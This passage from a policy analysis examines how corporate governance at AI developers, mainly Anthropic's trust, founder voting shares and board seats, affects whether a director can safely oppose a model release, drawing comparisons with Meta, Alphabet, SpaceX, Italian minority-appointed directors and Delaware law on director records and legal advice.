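| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The founders' share outweighs all the Class A shares together, so the founders can fill those three seats by themselves. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the company but have no vote on general matters. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class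 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The founders keep their 50.1 percent of the vote even if the company issues more stock or they give away almost all their other shares. But a majority of the founders must agree on how to use it. If they can't, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide an issue that divided the founders. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

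*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, quotes Anthropic calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

In arguing for the trust, Anthropic points out that the law lets a public benefit corporation's directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public for how they do it. The trust is supposed to supply that accountability when Anthropic's decisions have consequences far beyond the company.

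Both shares protect a cautious board from impatient investors, who cannot vote out directors for delaying a profitable model. The shares also leave investors powerless when they are the ones asking for caution, because only the trustees and the founders can change the board.

### What happens to a director who dissents

If one of the four trust-elected directors wants to hold back a model that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release, neither the founders nor the investors can ordinarily remove that director. The trustees can, but if they think the objection is sound, the director can keep the seat even when all six colleagues disagree.

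The director still has only one vote in seven and needs three allies. The other three trust-elected directors are the obvious ones, and the four of them could halt the release or dismiss Amodei as chief executive against the founders' wishes. But they could not remove him from the board as long as most of the founders supported him, because the founders could keep electing him to one of their three seats.

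Directors in those three seats have no comparable protection, because the founders can replace them. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of the board, held two of the seats before the offering. Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with preferred shares, held the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The general vote now fills that seat too, so the offering moved control of it from the investors to the founders.

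All of this assumes that the board votes on the release, which it may not. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, who has the final say over a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board. A dissenting director might therefore have to get the release onto the board's agenda before trying to stop it.

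The trustees can't stop a release themselves. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the S-1 denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise executives, question the directors they elected, and replace those directors. Replacing directors is a slow remedy when a release is days away, but the possibility of being replaced may make directors take the trustees' advice more seriously.

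The trust may have more direct powers. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to loops, the charter in force at the time required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. Advance notice would give the trustees time to press the directors, but not a veto, and transferring a model to another party is different from releasing a product to customers.

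### Who chooses the trustees

A director's security depends on the trustees, so it matters who picks them and what they might fear losing. The trust has five seats. According to Zinner, the existing trustees fill them by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice.

Four places were filled in late October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the trustees:

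- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology

Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trust's intended areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees became known for work in that field. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees and left in 2024. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

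This could hurt a director whose objection depends on technical evidence, such as a subtle change in how a model behaves when it detects a test. The trustees would have to judge the evidence with help from Anthropic's staff, whose managers might oppose the director. The trustees may be better placed to judge whether an executive has been candid with the board, which was the central issue at OpenAI in 2023.

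Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they do receive pay, which The Information put at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. They could lose that pay if they fall out with the other trustees. If renewing a term takes the same majority as appointing someone, two of the four trustees could deny a colleague another year.

Management also has some influence over who becomes a trustee. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Fontaine was appointed. Consultation isn't a veto, and it is reasonable for a body that has to work with the company. But trustees who value a good relationship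 with management may avoid candidates it strongly dislikes.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but other trustees can now see that an executive job is a possible next step, and any who want one have a reason not to antagonise the people who could offer it. Anthropic could remove that incentive by agreeing not to hire trustees for several years after they leave.

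### Who can change or end the trust

The trust would give directors little protection if the founders could abolish it during a dispute. Morley and colleagues described a failsafe that lets a large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise over time.

According to loops, the charter in force before the offering gave shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A voting agreement, also unpublished then, could have required the trust to appoint directors in a particular way.

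How easily the founders could change the trust depends heavily on the size of the required majority and whether their share counts towards it. Suppose, for illustration, that a change takes 85 percent of the general vote. The founders' share supplies 50.1 percentage points, so they need another 34.9 from Class A, or about 70 percent of its votes. If the threshold is two thirds, they need only about 33 percent of the Class A votes, and they own some Class A shares themselves. In both cases, nobody can change the trust without the founders.

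Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which makes the employees' special Class E shares important. According to Popular AI, these shares carry votes on specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as carrying tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

This could change how a crisis like OpenAI's would end. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote, and they got Altman back by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's trust-elected directors dismissed Amodei and the staff took his side, the founders and employees might be able to override the trust by voting. The employees could also protect the trust by refusing to support the founders. The outcome would depend on whom the staff believed, so a director planning to confront the chief executive would still need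 to persuade employees.

The balance of power will shift if the founders leave. Once their voting share lapses, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share ending up with someone who isn't committed to the mission. Even then, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. A dissenter could cite that obligation, but the new holder could replace the directors who accepted the argument.

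### The empty seat and the chief executive's tie-breaking vote

In 2026, a single vacancy ended the majority held by the trust's directors. From February, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. It gained an actual majority on 14 April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, resigned in May, so the majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board.

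That left six directors. The trust had elected Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were the two Amodeis and Razavi. According to loops, the charter let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

If the three trust-elected directors had voted to halt a release and the other three had voted against, Amodei would have broken the tie in management's favour. The motion would have failed even without his tie-break, because three votes out of six are not a majority. The tie-break would have mattered more if management had needed the board's approval for the release. In an ordinary company, a 3–3 vote would have blocked the release, but at Anthropic, Amodei could have approved it with what amounted to a second vote.

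| Trust-elected directors, all opposed to a release | Votes against and for | Result if the board must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Four, with every seat filled | 4–3 | Blocked |
| Three, under the ordinary rule | 3–3 | Blocked |
| Three, with the chief executive breaking ties | 3–3 | Approved |

While the seat stayed empty, the trust's three directors made up only half of the six-member board, so they could remove Amodei as chief executive only with help from Razavi or one of the founders. Amodei would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal and so could not have broken a tie, but a tie would have left him in office anyway.

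These counts assume that directors vote with whoever elected them, but they do not have to. Razavi represented investors, who might sometimes want a model held back to protect the company's reputation, and a trust-elected director might agree with management. But a safety structure has to work when the two sides disagree, and in those months the trust's directors could not win such a dispute alone.

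The trust could have fixed this at any time by appointing a director. A search for a good director can reasonably take several months, especially before a large share offering, so the delay is not evidence that management obstructed the appointment. The delay was still harmful, because it left the trustees without a majority while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the offering. If that charter keeps the tie-break, a vacancy in any of the trust's four seats can again give the chief executive the deciding vote. With all four filled, the board has seven directors and cannot tie unless someone abstains or is absent. Zinner notes that filling one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may not be entirely free to fill them.

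### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, so the founders can't remove either from the board. This gives them better protection than OpenAI's committee members have.

Anthropic's committee looks weaker in other respects. OpenAI's committee can halt a release under agreements with two attorneys general, while Anthropic's has no publicly known power to do so. If it can only review risks and advise the board, a member who objects to a release has to persuade the full board, even after persuading the committee.

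The committee has two members, so one worried member can stop it from endorsing management's plan but can't get it to recommend a delay unless the other agrees. Narasimhan's experience in an industry where regulators demand safety evidence before a product goes on sale could be useful, but he also has a large company to run. Neither man is an AI safety researcher, so the committee would not meet Fan and Nguyen's proposed standard of three experts in the field.

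Anthropic's nominating committee is less independent than a listed company's usually is. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on the committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but its power has allowed an executive to help with nominations.

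The practical effect may be small, since the trust elects four directors and the founders can already fill the other three seats. But the committee also receives advance notice of new trustees, so a co-founder on it could try to talk the trustees out of an appointment before it takes effect.

### What the trust's record shows

Nolan (2026) reports, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, then put its first model of that class on sale to the public on 9 June 2026. The trustees may have influenced the initial restriction, because they advise the company's leaders on major decisions about risk and, according to The Information, often attend board meetings. But executives could have reached the same decision without them. The evidence of the trustees' influence would be much stronger if they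 or their directors had stopped a release that management wanted.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

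Mowshowitz understood from the share filing that Anthropic's position is that slowing down does little good unless the whole industry does it. A safety-minded trustee could honestly accept that argument, so the lack of public protest in February doesn't prove that the trustees were timid. The trust's directors also did not yet have a majority, so they could not have blocked the change by themselves. They have had less excuse for later decisions, except during the months when Kreps's seat was empty.

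Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This counts against the claim that Anthropic will never accept a commercial cost for safety. It is only weak evidence that the trust constrains the company, because the chief executive chose the delay and nobody is known to have forced him to.

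The departures from the trust and the board don't look like protests either. Cuéllar took a job at the company. When he joined the trust, Anthropic published a statement in which Zach Robinson, a departing trustee, praised the company's commitment to its mission. loops presumed that Kreps left the board because of a conflict of interest. No director or trustee is publicly known to have voted against management on safety, but Anthropic does not publish their votes. Some may have objected in private and got what they wanted.

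No public dispute has therefore tested the founders' power to fill three seats against the trustees' power to fill four. Until one does, a trust-elected director who is thinking of opposing Amodei can't be sure the trustees would refuse if the founders, and perhaps most of the staff, asked them to choose someone else.

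## Who appoints and removes the director, and for how long

To stay on the board, a director elected by Anthropic's trust needs the trustees' support, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit needs the support of fellow directors, and a director of an ordinary company needs the support of whoever holds most of the votes. A company can make a seat safer by limiting the grounds for removal, lengthening the term or letting someone else choose the director. Only the last of these has much evidence behind it as a way to get directors to speak up.

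### The unprotected seat

Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a Delaware director without giving a reason. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes general exceptions for companies with staggered boards and for those that use cumulative voting, a method of election that helps smaller shareholders win seats.

Delaware judges have stopped companies from adding their own protections for directors. In 2015, VAALCO Energy's board announced that any attempt to remove its directors would be void, because the company's charter and bylaws allowed removal only for cause. A judge struck down those provisions, holding that only a staggered board or cumulative voting can justify them (Jones Day, 2016). Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) describes a later ruling that struck down a bylaw Nutrisystem's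 board had adopted, which required a two-thirds vote for removal. OpenAI Group also requires a two-thirds shareholder vote, but the requirement is in its certificate of incorporation, which a board can't rewrite by itself.

A Delaware company that elects its whole board every year can't simply promise a safety-minded director that they will lose their seat only for misconduct.

### Founder-controlled AI developers

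At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes, so he can remove a director early or wait for the yearly election.

Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, has a similar structure with two founders. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) gives ten votes to each Class B share, one to each Class A share and none to Class C. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held slightly more than half of the votes in recent years, mostly through Class B. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove any director with or without cause, so the two founders can do it together but neither can alone.

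Some provisions of Alphabet's charter would slow founders trying to remove a dissenting director. Shareholders can act only at a meeting, although holders of more than 20 percent of the votes can call one. The remaining directors fill any vacancy. The company also can't use the stock exchange's exemptions for controlled companies unless two thirds of the votes approve, and even then most of its directors must be outsiders. A founder who wanted to punish a dissenter would therefore have to act fairly publicly and could not directly pick the replacement, at least until the next annual election.

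SpaceX gives its founder, Elon Musk, much more power. It became an AI developer in early 2026 when it acquired his company xAI (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, dated 15 June 2026, lets holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51 percent of the board, rounded up to a whole number of directors. They can remove those directors without cause, and a majority of all the votes can remove the others. Shareholders can do either by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice.

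RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* described a nine-member board. The Class B holders would elect five of the directors, and all shareholders together would elect the other four. Musk controls both votes, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share offering. He could remove any of the other eight directors with a signed document. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, told SpaceX that buyers of its ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" in governing it.

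As long as any of SpaceX's Class B shares exist, nobody can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director without a majority vote of those shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that such a provision is not common, and that controlling shareholders usually let the board decide whether to dismiss a chief executive and "rely on their power to replace the board". A majority of Meta's directors could at least dismiss Zuckerberg and force him to replace them in public, but SpaceX's other directors could not remove Musk without his consent, even by a unanimous vote.

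In early 2024, Musk described a weaker form of control as enough at Tesla, his car company. He wrote that he wanted about 25 percent of the votes before making it a leader in AI. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes him as describing this share as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

These founders may never use their powers against a director over safety. The powers still affect dissent, because a director deciding whether to object knows who can end their term.

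### Removal only for cause and staggered terms

If shareholders need cause to remove a director, they generally have to show serious misconduct or neglect. An honest disagreement about whether a model is safe should not qualify. A Delaware company usually gets this protection by staggering its board, so that only one of two or three groups of directors is elected each year.

A hostile majority of shareholders needs two annual meetings to win control of a nine-member board divided into three groups, because it can replace only three directors at each meeting. Companies adopted this structure mainly as a defence against takeovers. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) explains that a buyer has to keep an offer open for a long time because a company can leave up to 13 months between annual meetings.

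A staggered term protects dissenting directors most when they object early in the term. A director who objects just after being elected has almost three years before the next vote, while one who objects just before the annual meeting may have only weeks. Shareholders can also abolish staggered terms by amending the charter, if the board proposes it. Citadel's board proposed this in the dispute behind *Roven v. Cotter* (Justia), and one of its directors sued because the change would allow his removal without cause.

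Staggered terms also protect directors who want to release models too quickly. If the OpenAI Foundation had to wait for such terms to expire, it could not promptly replace a reckless majority on the company's board. At Meta and Anthropic, staggered terms will begin only after the founders lose their special voting power, so they will not protect directors from the founders before then.

There is good evidence that staggered terms protect directors from shareholders, but it comes from disputes between shareholders and directors. It doesn't show that directors with longer terms oppose management more often.

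### What losing an election costs

In *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests*, Fos describes a study with Margarita Tsoutsoura of every US proxy contest from 1996 to 2010. In these contests, dissatisfied shareholders nominate their own candidates to run against the board's. They tracked what happened to the sitting directors' seats on other companies' boards.

Directors whom shareholders voted out were expected to lose 0.81 of a seat on other boards, compared with 0.36 for those who stood and kept their seats. Part of that gap may arise because shareholders vote out the weakest directors, who would have lost other seats anyway. To address this, Fos and Tsoutsoura used staggered boards as a natural experiment. They compared directors of the same company who differed mainly in whether they faced the vote, since a schedule fixed long before the contest determined who was up for election that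 year.

Directors who were up for election in a contest lost an average of 0.65 seats on other boards, while colleagues who were not up for election lost 0.44. Exposure to the contest therefore accounted for a loss of about a fifth of a seat. The colleagues' substantial losses suggest that a protected term doesn't shield a director from the reputation of a troubled company. Independent directors lost more than executives did. Fos estimates that facing a contest costs the median director more than $1.9 million in total income before retirement.

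Most American directors never face a rival candidate. In an uncontested election, shareholders at many companies can only vote for a nominee or withhold their votes, and a single vote in favour is enough to win. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2016), in *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, examined whether withheld votes matter anyway. They use "dissent" to mean shareholders withholding votes from a director, not a director disagreeing with management.

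In a study of director elections, directors from whom shareholders withheld even 30 percent of the votes were more likely to leave within a year. Those who stayed were more likely to lose important committee posts and had fewer opportunities at other companies. The effect on departures was especially strong where directors faced election every year, so longer terms seem to weaken this pressure. The published version of the study covers 83,496 elections from 2003 to 2014, according to *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aliuddin, 2020), a summary for investment professionals. The pattern also held among directors of the same company, which makes it unlikely that the votes merely reflected anger at the company as a whole.

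Directors who lose a shareholder vote can stay on the board if a controlling shareholder supports them. Aggarwal and colleagues quote a news report about Cablevision, which the Dolan family controlled, where three directors lost shareholder votes in both 2010 and 2012 but stayed on the board. At Hewlett-Packard, which had no controlling family, three directors won majorities, but two of them still resigned and the third stepped down as chair.

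Investors who dislike a delayed release could withhold their votes from a safety-minded director and push the director out without winning a removal vote. Investors don't vote on the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects. Neither study covers directors who lost their seats for opposing management. Other companies may judge a director differently if a founder, rather than a broad group of shareholders, voted them out.

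### A single long term

A director appointed for a single term of, say, six years would from the start have no need to worry about reappointment. The Chinese independent directors who objected near the end of their tenure had little time left to follow up.

The Delaware Code lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors for whatever term the charter states, even if other directors serve for one year. By default, however, the holders of that class can still remove those directors without cause. A six-year term would then protect directors from the threat of non-renewal but not from the threat of dismissal, so the company would also have to limit removal.

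A single term has other drawbacks. A poorly chosen director stays for the full six years. The board also loses each director just when they know the company best, and has to find a successor in a field with few experts. In the last year or two, the director may start looking for their next job, perhaps at the same company or one of its investors.

Under Italy's corporate governance code, directors no longer count as independent once they have served nine of the past twelve years, on the theory that long service brings them too close to the company. Long, secure terms let directors object, but also give them time to become friends with the executives. None of the studies discussed here compares directors on single long terms with directors who can seek another term.

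### Letting minority shareholders fill some seats

Cumulative voting lets a shareholder put all their votes on one candidate. If an election fills *n* seats, a group with more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes can be sure of winning one of them. On a nine-member board, that is just over 10 percent. The same number of votes can block the director's removal without cause, unless shareholders remove the entire board at once.

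Meta's outside shareholders have slightly more than 40 percent of the votes. If Meta used cumulative voting to fill its 12 seats and these shareholders coordinated perfectly, they could elect five directors, because five seats require just over 5/13 of the votes, or 38.5 percent. Under ordinary voting, they can't be sure of electing any. Staggering the board makes cumulative voting less effective, because when only three seats are up for election, a group needs more than 25 percent of the votes to win one. Alphabet's charter prohibits cumulative voting.

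Italy gets a similar result by a simpler method and is the best test of what happens when someone other than the dominant shareholder fills a board seat. Most listed Italian companies have a dominant shareholder. Since 2005, the law has required them to elect directors from competing lists, which any shareholder or group with a minimum stake, generally 1 to 2 percent, can propose. The list with the most votes supplies most of the board, but at least one director must come from the runner-up. To prevent a dominant shareholder from arranging a friendly second list, the law excludes lists with ties to the winner.

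Large investment funds usually propose the second list through their trade association. By 2015, institutional investors had appointed an average of 2.3 directors at large companies, or about 19 percent of the board. They often nominate only a few candidates even when they could win more seats, because they don't want to be treated as controlling the company.

*Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016) searched company filings and the financial press from 2003 to early 2016 for open conflicts involving independent directors. It found 54 cases at 26 companies: 26 resignations, 23 votes against and 5 abstentions. It compared these with 73 cases in which an independent director left or abstained without stated disagreement.

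| | Open conflict | No stated disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholders had appointed the director | 42.5% | 5.4% |
| Director's average pay | €113,269 | €45,433 |
| Chief executive also chaired the board | 11.1% | 28.7% |
| Average share of stock held by insiders and large holders | 35.2% | 50.1% |

These percentages imply that 23 of the 27 cases involving minority-appointed directors were open conflicts, compared with 31 of the 100 involving other independent directors. Who had chosen the director apparently mattered much more than age, gender or education, which made no clear difference.

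The directors mostly resigned over how the company was governed, such as how its board worked. They voted no most often on deals with related parties, where a dominant shareholder may profit at the others' expense, so minority shareholders had a direct financial interest in those objections. This suggests that directors look after the concerns of whoever appointed them, even though Italian law requires them to serve the whole company. An investor-appointed director at an AI company might fight a bad deal with the founder and still vote for a risky release. For directors to protect safety, whoever appoints them has to care about it, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors.

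The study has several weaknesses as a test of whether dissenting directors are protected. Marchetti and colleagues compared dissenters with directors who left or abstained quietly, rather than with all the directors who stayed and voted yes, so their figures don't show how likely a minority-appointed director is to dissent. A few individuals objected repeatedly. Dissenters' higher pay may partly reflect company size, since conflicts were more common at large companies. Nearly half of the cases were resignations, so many of these directors spoke up only as they left. The study doesn't report whether those who voted no won another term or changed the decision.

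About three quarters of the conflicts happened after 2010. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the 2005 reform took several years to change boards, because Italian companies usually elect them every three years, and that the financial crisis also caused more disputes. Directors also became less likely to dissent alone, and in 2014 none did. That fits the theory that directors speak up when they expect support, and a second minority-appointed director is an obvious source of it.

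Share prices rose by an average of 2.7 percent, relative to the market, in the two days around resignations over a conflict. They fell by 0.7 percent when a director voted no, and by 1 percent when that director was a minority appointee. Investors may have expected a resignation to bring changes, or been glad that the director had gone. A split vote may have made them doubt the decision. The 2.7 and 0.7 percent averages come from only 19 cases each, and other company news may have moved the prices. Marchetti and colleagues point out that Dewally and Peck also found gains in the United States after resignations over conflicts, but those gains came over the following months, after an initial fall.

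Minority-appointed directors may also have influence that doesn't show up in conflicts. In a second study, *Disclosing Directors* (2018), Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo found that companies with such directors disclosed more information and, to some extent, better information.

The Italian system protects the selection of directors better than it protects them once they are on the board. Some companies' bylaws end the whole board's term if one or several directors resign, and shareholders then vote again. Under such a clause, a minority director can threaten to resign to gain leverage. But the dominant shareholder's directors could also resign to force a dissenter off the board, and then return at the next election.

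### What a secure seat cannot do

Making directors impossible to remove also protects those who don't read the test results, or who misunderstand them and block a useful model. The threat of losing an election is one of the few penalties directors face, and the American studies suggest it is a real one. Letting only the appointing body remove a director keeps some of that discipline, but the director then depends on that body's judgment and courage.

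Directors can also sideline a colleague they can't remove. Unless the charter or bylaws prevent it, a majority could delegate decisions about releases to a committee that excludes the dissenter, who would stay on the board but have no vote on those decisions.

The majority may also be able to enlarge the board. In Delaware, the bylaws usually set the number of directors, and many charters let the board amend the bylaws. If a board of nine with one safety seat adds six members, that seat becomes one of fifteen. Musk's arrangement at SpaceX prevents this kind of dilution by guaranteeing the Class B holders a percentage of the seats. If the company enlarged its board from nine to fifteen, the Class B holders would elect eight directors instead of five. A company could similarly protect safety directors by reserving a share of the seats for them on the board and on any committee that decides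 on releases.

Secure tenure may also fail to change how a director behaves. The directors in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's Israeli study almost never voted no, even though they did not owe their seats to the chief executive. The Italian directors who did object had been chosen by people with a reason to want objections. A director who dislikes conflict will probably stay quiet even with a six-year term.

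## Information, disclosure and legal cover for a dissenting director

A director with a secure seat can still lose an argument for lack of evidence, or drop it for fear of a lawsuit. Delaware law gives directors broad access to company records, but much less support if they want to tell outsiders what the records show.

### The right to company records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporate code lets a director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. The law firm Morris James describes the access of a director with such a purpose as "virtually unfettered", at least equal to that of the other directors and broader than a stockholder's. If the company refuses, the director can sue, and the company must prove that the purpose is improper. It would find that hard to do if the director wanted to check whether a model is safe to release.

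The right covers records, so it doesn't oblige an engineer to answer questions or the company to run another test. Whether it includes hands-on use of an unreleased model is unclear. Only current directors have this right. Katten, another law firm, describes a Delaware case in which Robert King, an alleged former director who owned no stock, wanted to find out whether a company had used his name without permission. The court held that he had no right to its records. A director who is thinking of resigning in protest should therefore ask for the documents before resigning.

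### When a board can withhold legal advice

Executives sometimes answer a safety question by saying that the company's lawyers have given their approval. At OpenAI, Altman told Mira Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review, and she checked this with the company's top lawyer. A director who doubts such a statement will want to read the legal advice. The standard case on whether the company can withhold it is *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013).

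Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of its largest stockholder, OTK Associates. He also sat on a special board committee that was considering the company's strategic options. In mid-March 2013, OTK announced that it would contest the next board election. Kalisman claimed that the committee then withheld information from him, according to Wachtell Lipton's *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013). He sued to block a proposed transaction and asked for the legal advice behind it. The company refused, citing attorney-client privilege.

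The judge sided with Kalisman, because a company cannot use the privilege against some of its directors while sharing the advice with others. The company's lawyers and the committee's had to give him their communications with the other directors, and even the law firms' internal messages, as O'Bryan (2013), in *Court Orders Company to Provide Privileged Communications to Dissident Director*, explains. Reed Smith (2013) lists three exceptions that the court recognised:

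- The parties agreed in advance to limit a director's access, although such an agreement might stop the director from doing the job properly.
- The board set up a special committee without the director, and the director knew about it.
- The director and the company had become such clear opponents that the director could no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the company's lawyers.

The last exception is the most dangerous for a dissenter. Disagreeing about a model's safety should not be enough to trigger it, since Kalisman won even though his side was openly fighting for control of the board. Threatening to sue the company comes much closer to triggering it, so a director who expects a serious dispute should request the legal advice before making threats.

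A chief executive can't invoke these exceptions alone. In a 2020 case about the office company WeWork, Chancellor Bouchard of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that management alone has no authority to withhold the company's privileged information from a director. The board or one of its committees has to make that decision.

A safety committee could use the committee exception to keep its legal advice private. In a dispute at the broadcaster CBS, directors tied to the controlling stockholder won access to most of the legal advice they asked for, but not to the special committee's communications with its own lawyers, according to the National Law Review. If Anthropic's safety and risk committee hired its own lawyers, it could probably take advice on delaying a release without having to show it to the founders on the board. A majority could also form a committee to keep legal advice from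 a safety-minded director.

The courts may also be too slow. The judge ruled for Kalisman on 17 April, about a month after OTK's announcement. That is quick for a lawsuit, but an AI company could release a disputed model in that time.

### Staff, outside evaluators and an independent lawyer

Safety staff can tell a director which tests the company skipped and which results surprised them, information that board papers may leave out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives directors one route to this information. It requires the largest AI developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share those reports and its responses with its directors at least once a quarter, except with a director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. But a warning filed just after one update may not reach the board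 until almost three months later, so a director in a safety seat would do better with a standing right to talk to safety staff without their managers present.

Outside evaluators are useful because the chief executive does not control their careers, although the company usually pays them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The draft Great American AI Act, an earlier proposal in Congress, would have required audits at least twice a year and given auditors access to unredacted records, systems and staff, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. This would have given auditors a clearer right to question employees than directors have under Delaware law.

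An outside evaluator's report can also weaken the other directors' legal protection. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from executives or from carefully chosen experts. A majority that relies on management's summary to approve a release normally has that protection. But if the dissenter has sent every director an outside report that contradicts the summary, the majority's reliance on the summary becomes harder to defend.

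A director may need a separate lawyer because the company's lawyers represent the company. They can explain what the board may do, but they can't advise one director on how to oppose the rest. The director's own lawyer can, and the attorney-client privilege over that advice belongs to the director. The director pays for this lawyer unless the company has agreed in advance to do so. A committee with its own budget for lawyers and technical experts doesn't have to ask the managers it is investigating for money.

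### What a dissent in the minutes does

In Delaware, directors can escape liability for unlawful dividends and share buybacks by having their dissent entered in the minutes. There is no general rule that a silent director agreed with the majority. For other decisions, including model releases, a recorded objection is only evidence, though it may be important. If a model causes serious harm and stockholders accuse the board of ignoring warnings in bad faith, the minutes will help the director who objected and hurt those who had read the objection and voted for the release anyway.

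This gives a detailed objection some force before the vote. Directors who are willing to outvote a colleague may prefer another week of testing to having the danger described in the minutes. They can also try to keep that description short, because boards usually approve the minutes at a later meeting. A dissenter can guard against this by sending every director a written statement beforehand and asking the company secretary to file it with the board papers.

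The public can't read a company's board minutes, but regulators and opponents in a lawsuit can often obtain them, as can stockholders who show a proper purpose. Since March 2025, Delaware law has specified the core documents a company must produce for stockholders and let the company impose reasonable limits on how they use them (Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella, 2025). These documents include board minutes and the materials that directors received for a decision. Before the change, stockholders could sometimes also get directors' emails and texts, as Skadden (2021) warned boards. Stockholders are now less likely to see an objection that a director made only in a private message, so recording it in the board papers matters more.

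### Publishing safety votes or reporting them

In China, regulators and journalists acted on directors' dissents because companies had to disclose them. A similar rule for AI companies could require them to publish how each director voted on every major release. Companies could most easily evade it by not holding a vote, which Delaware law allows, so the rule would also have to require the board to vote.

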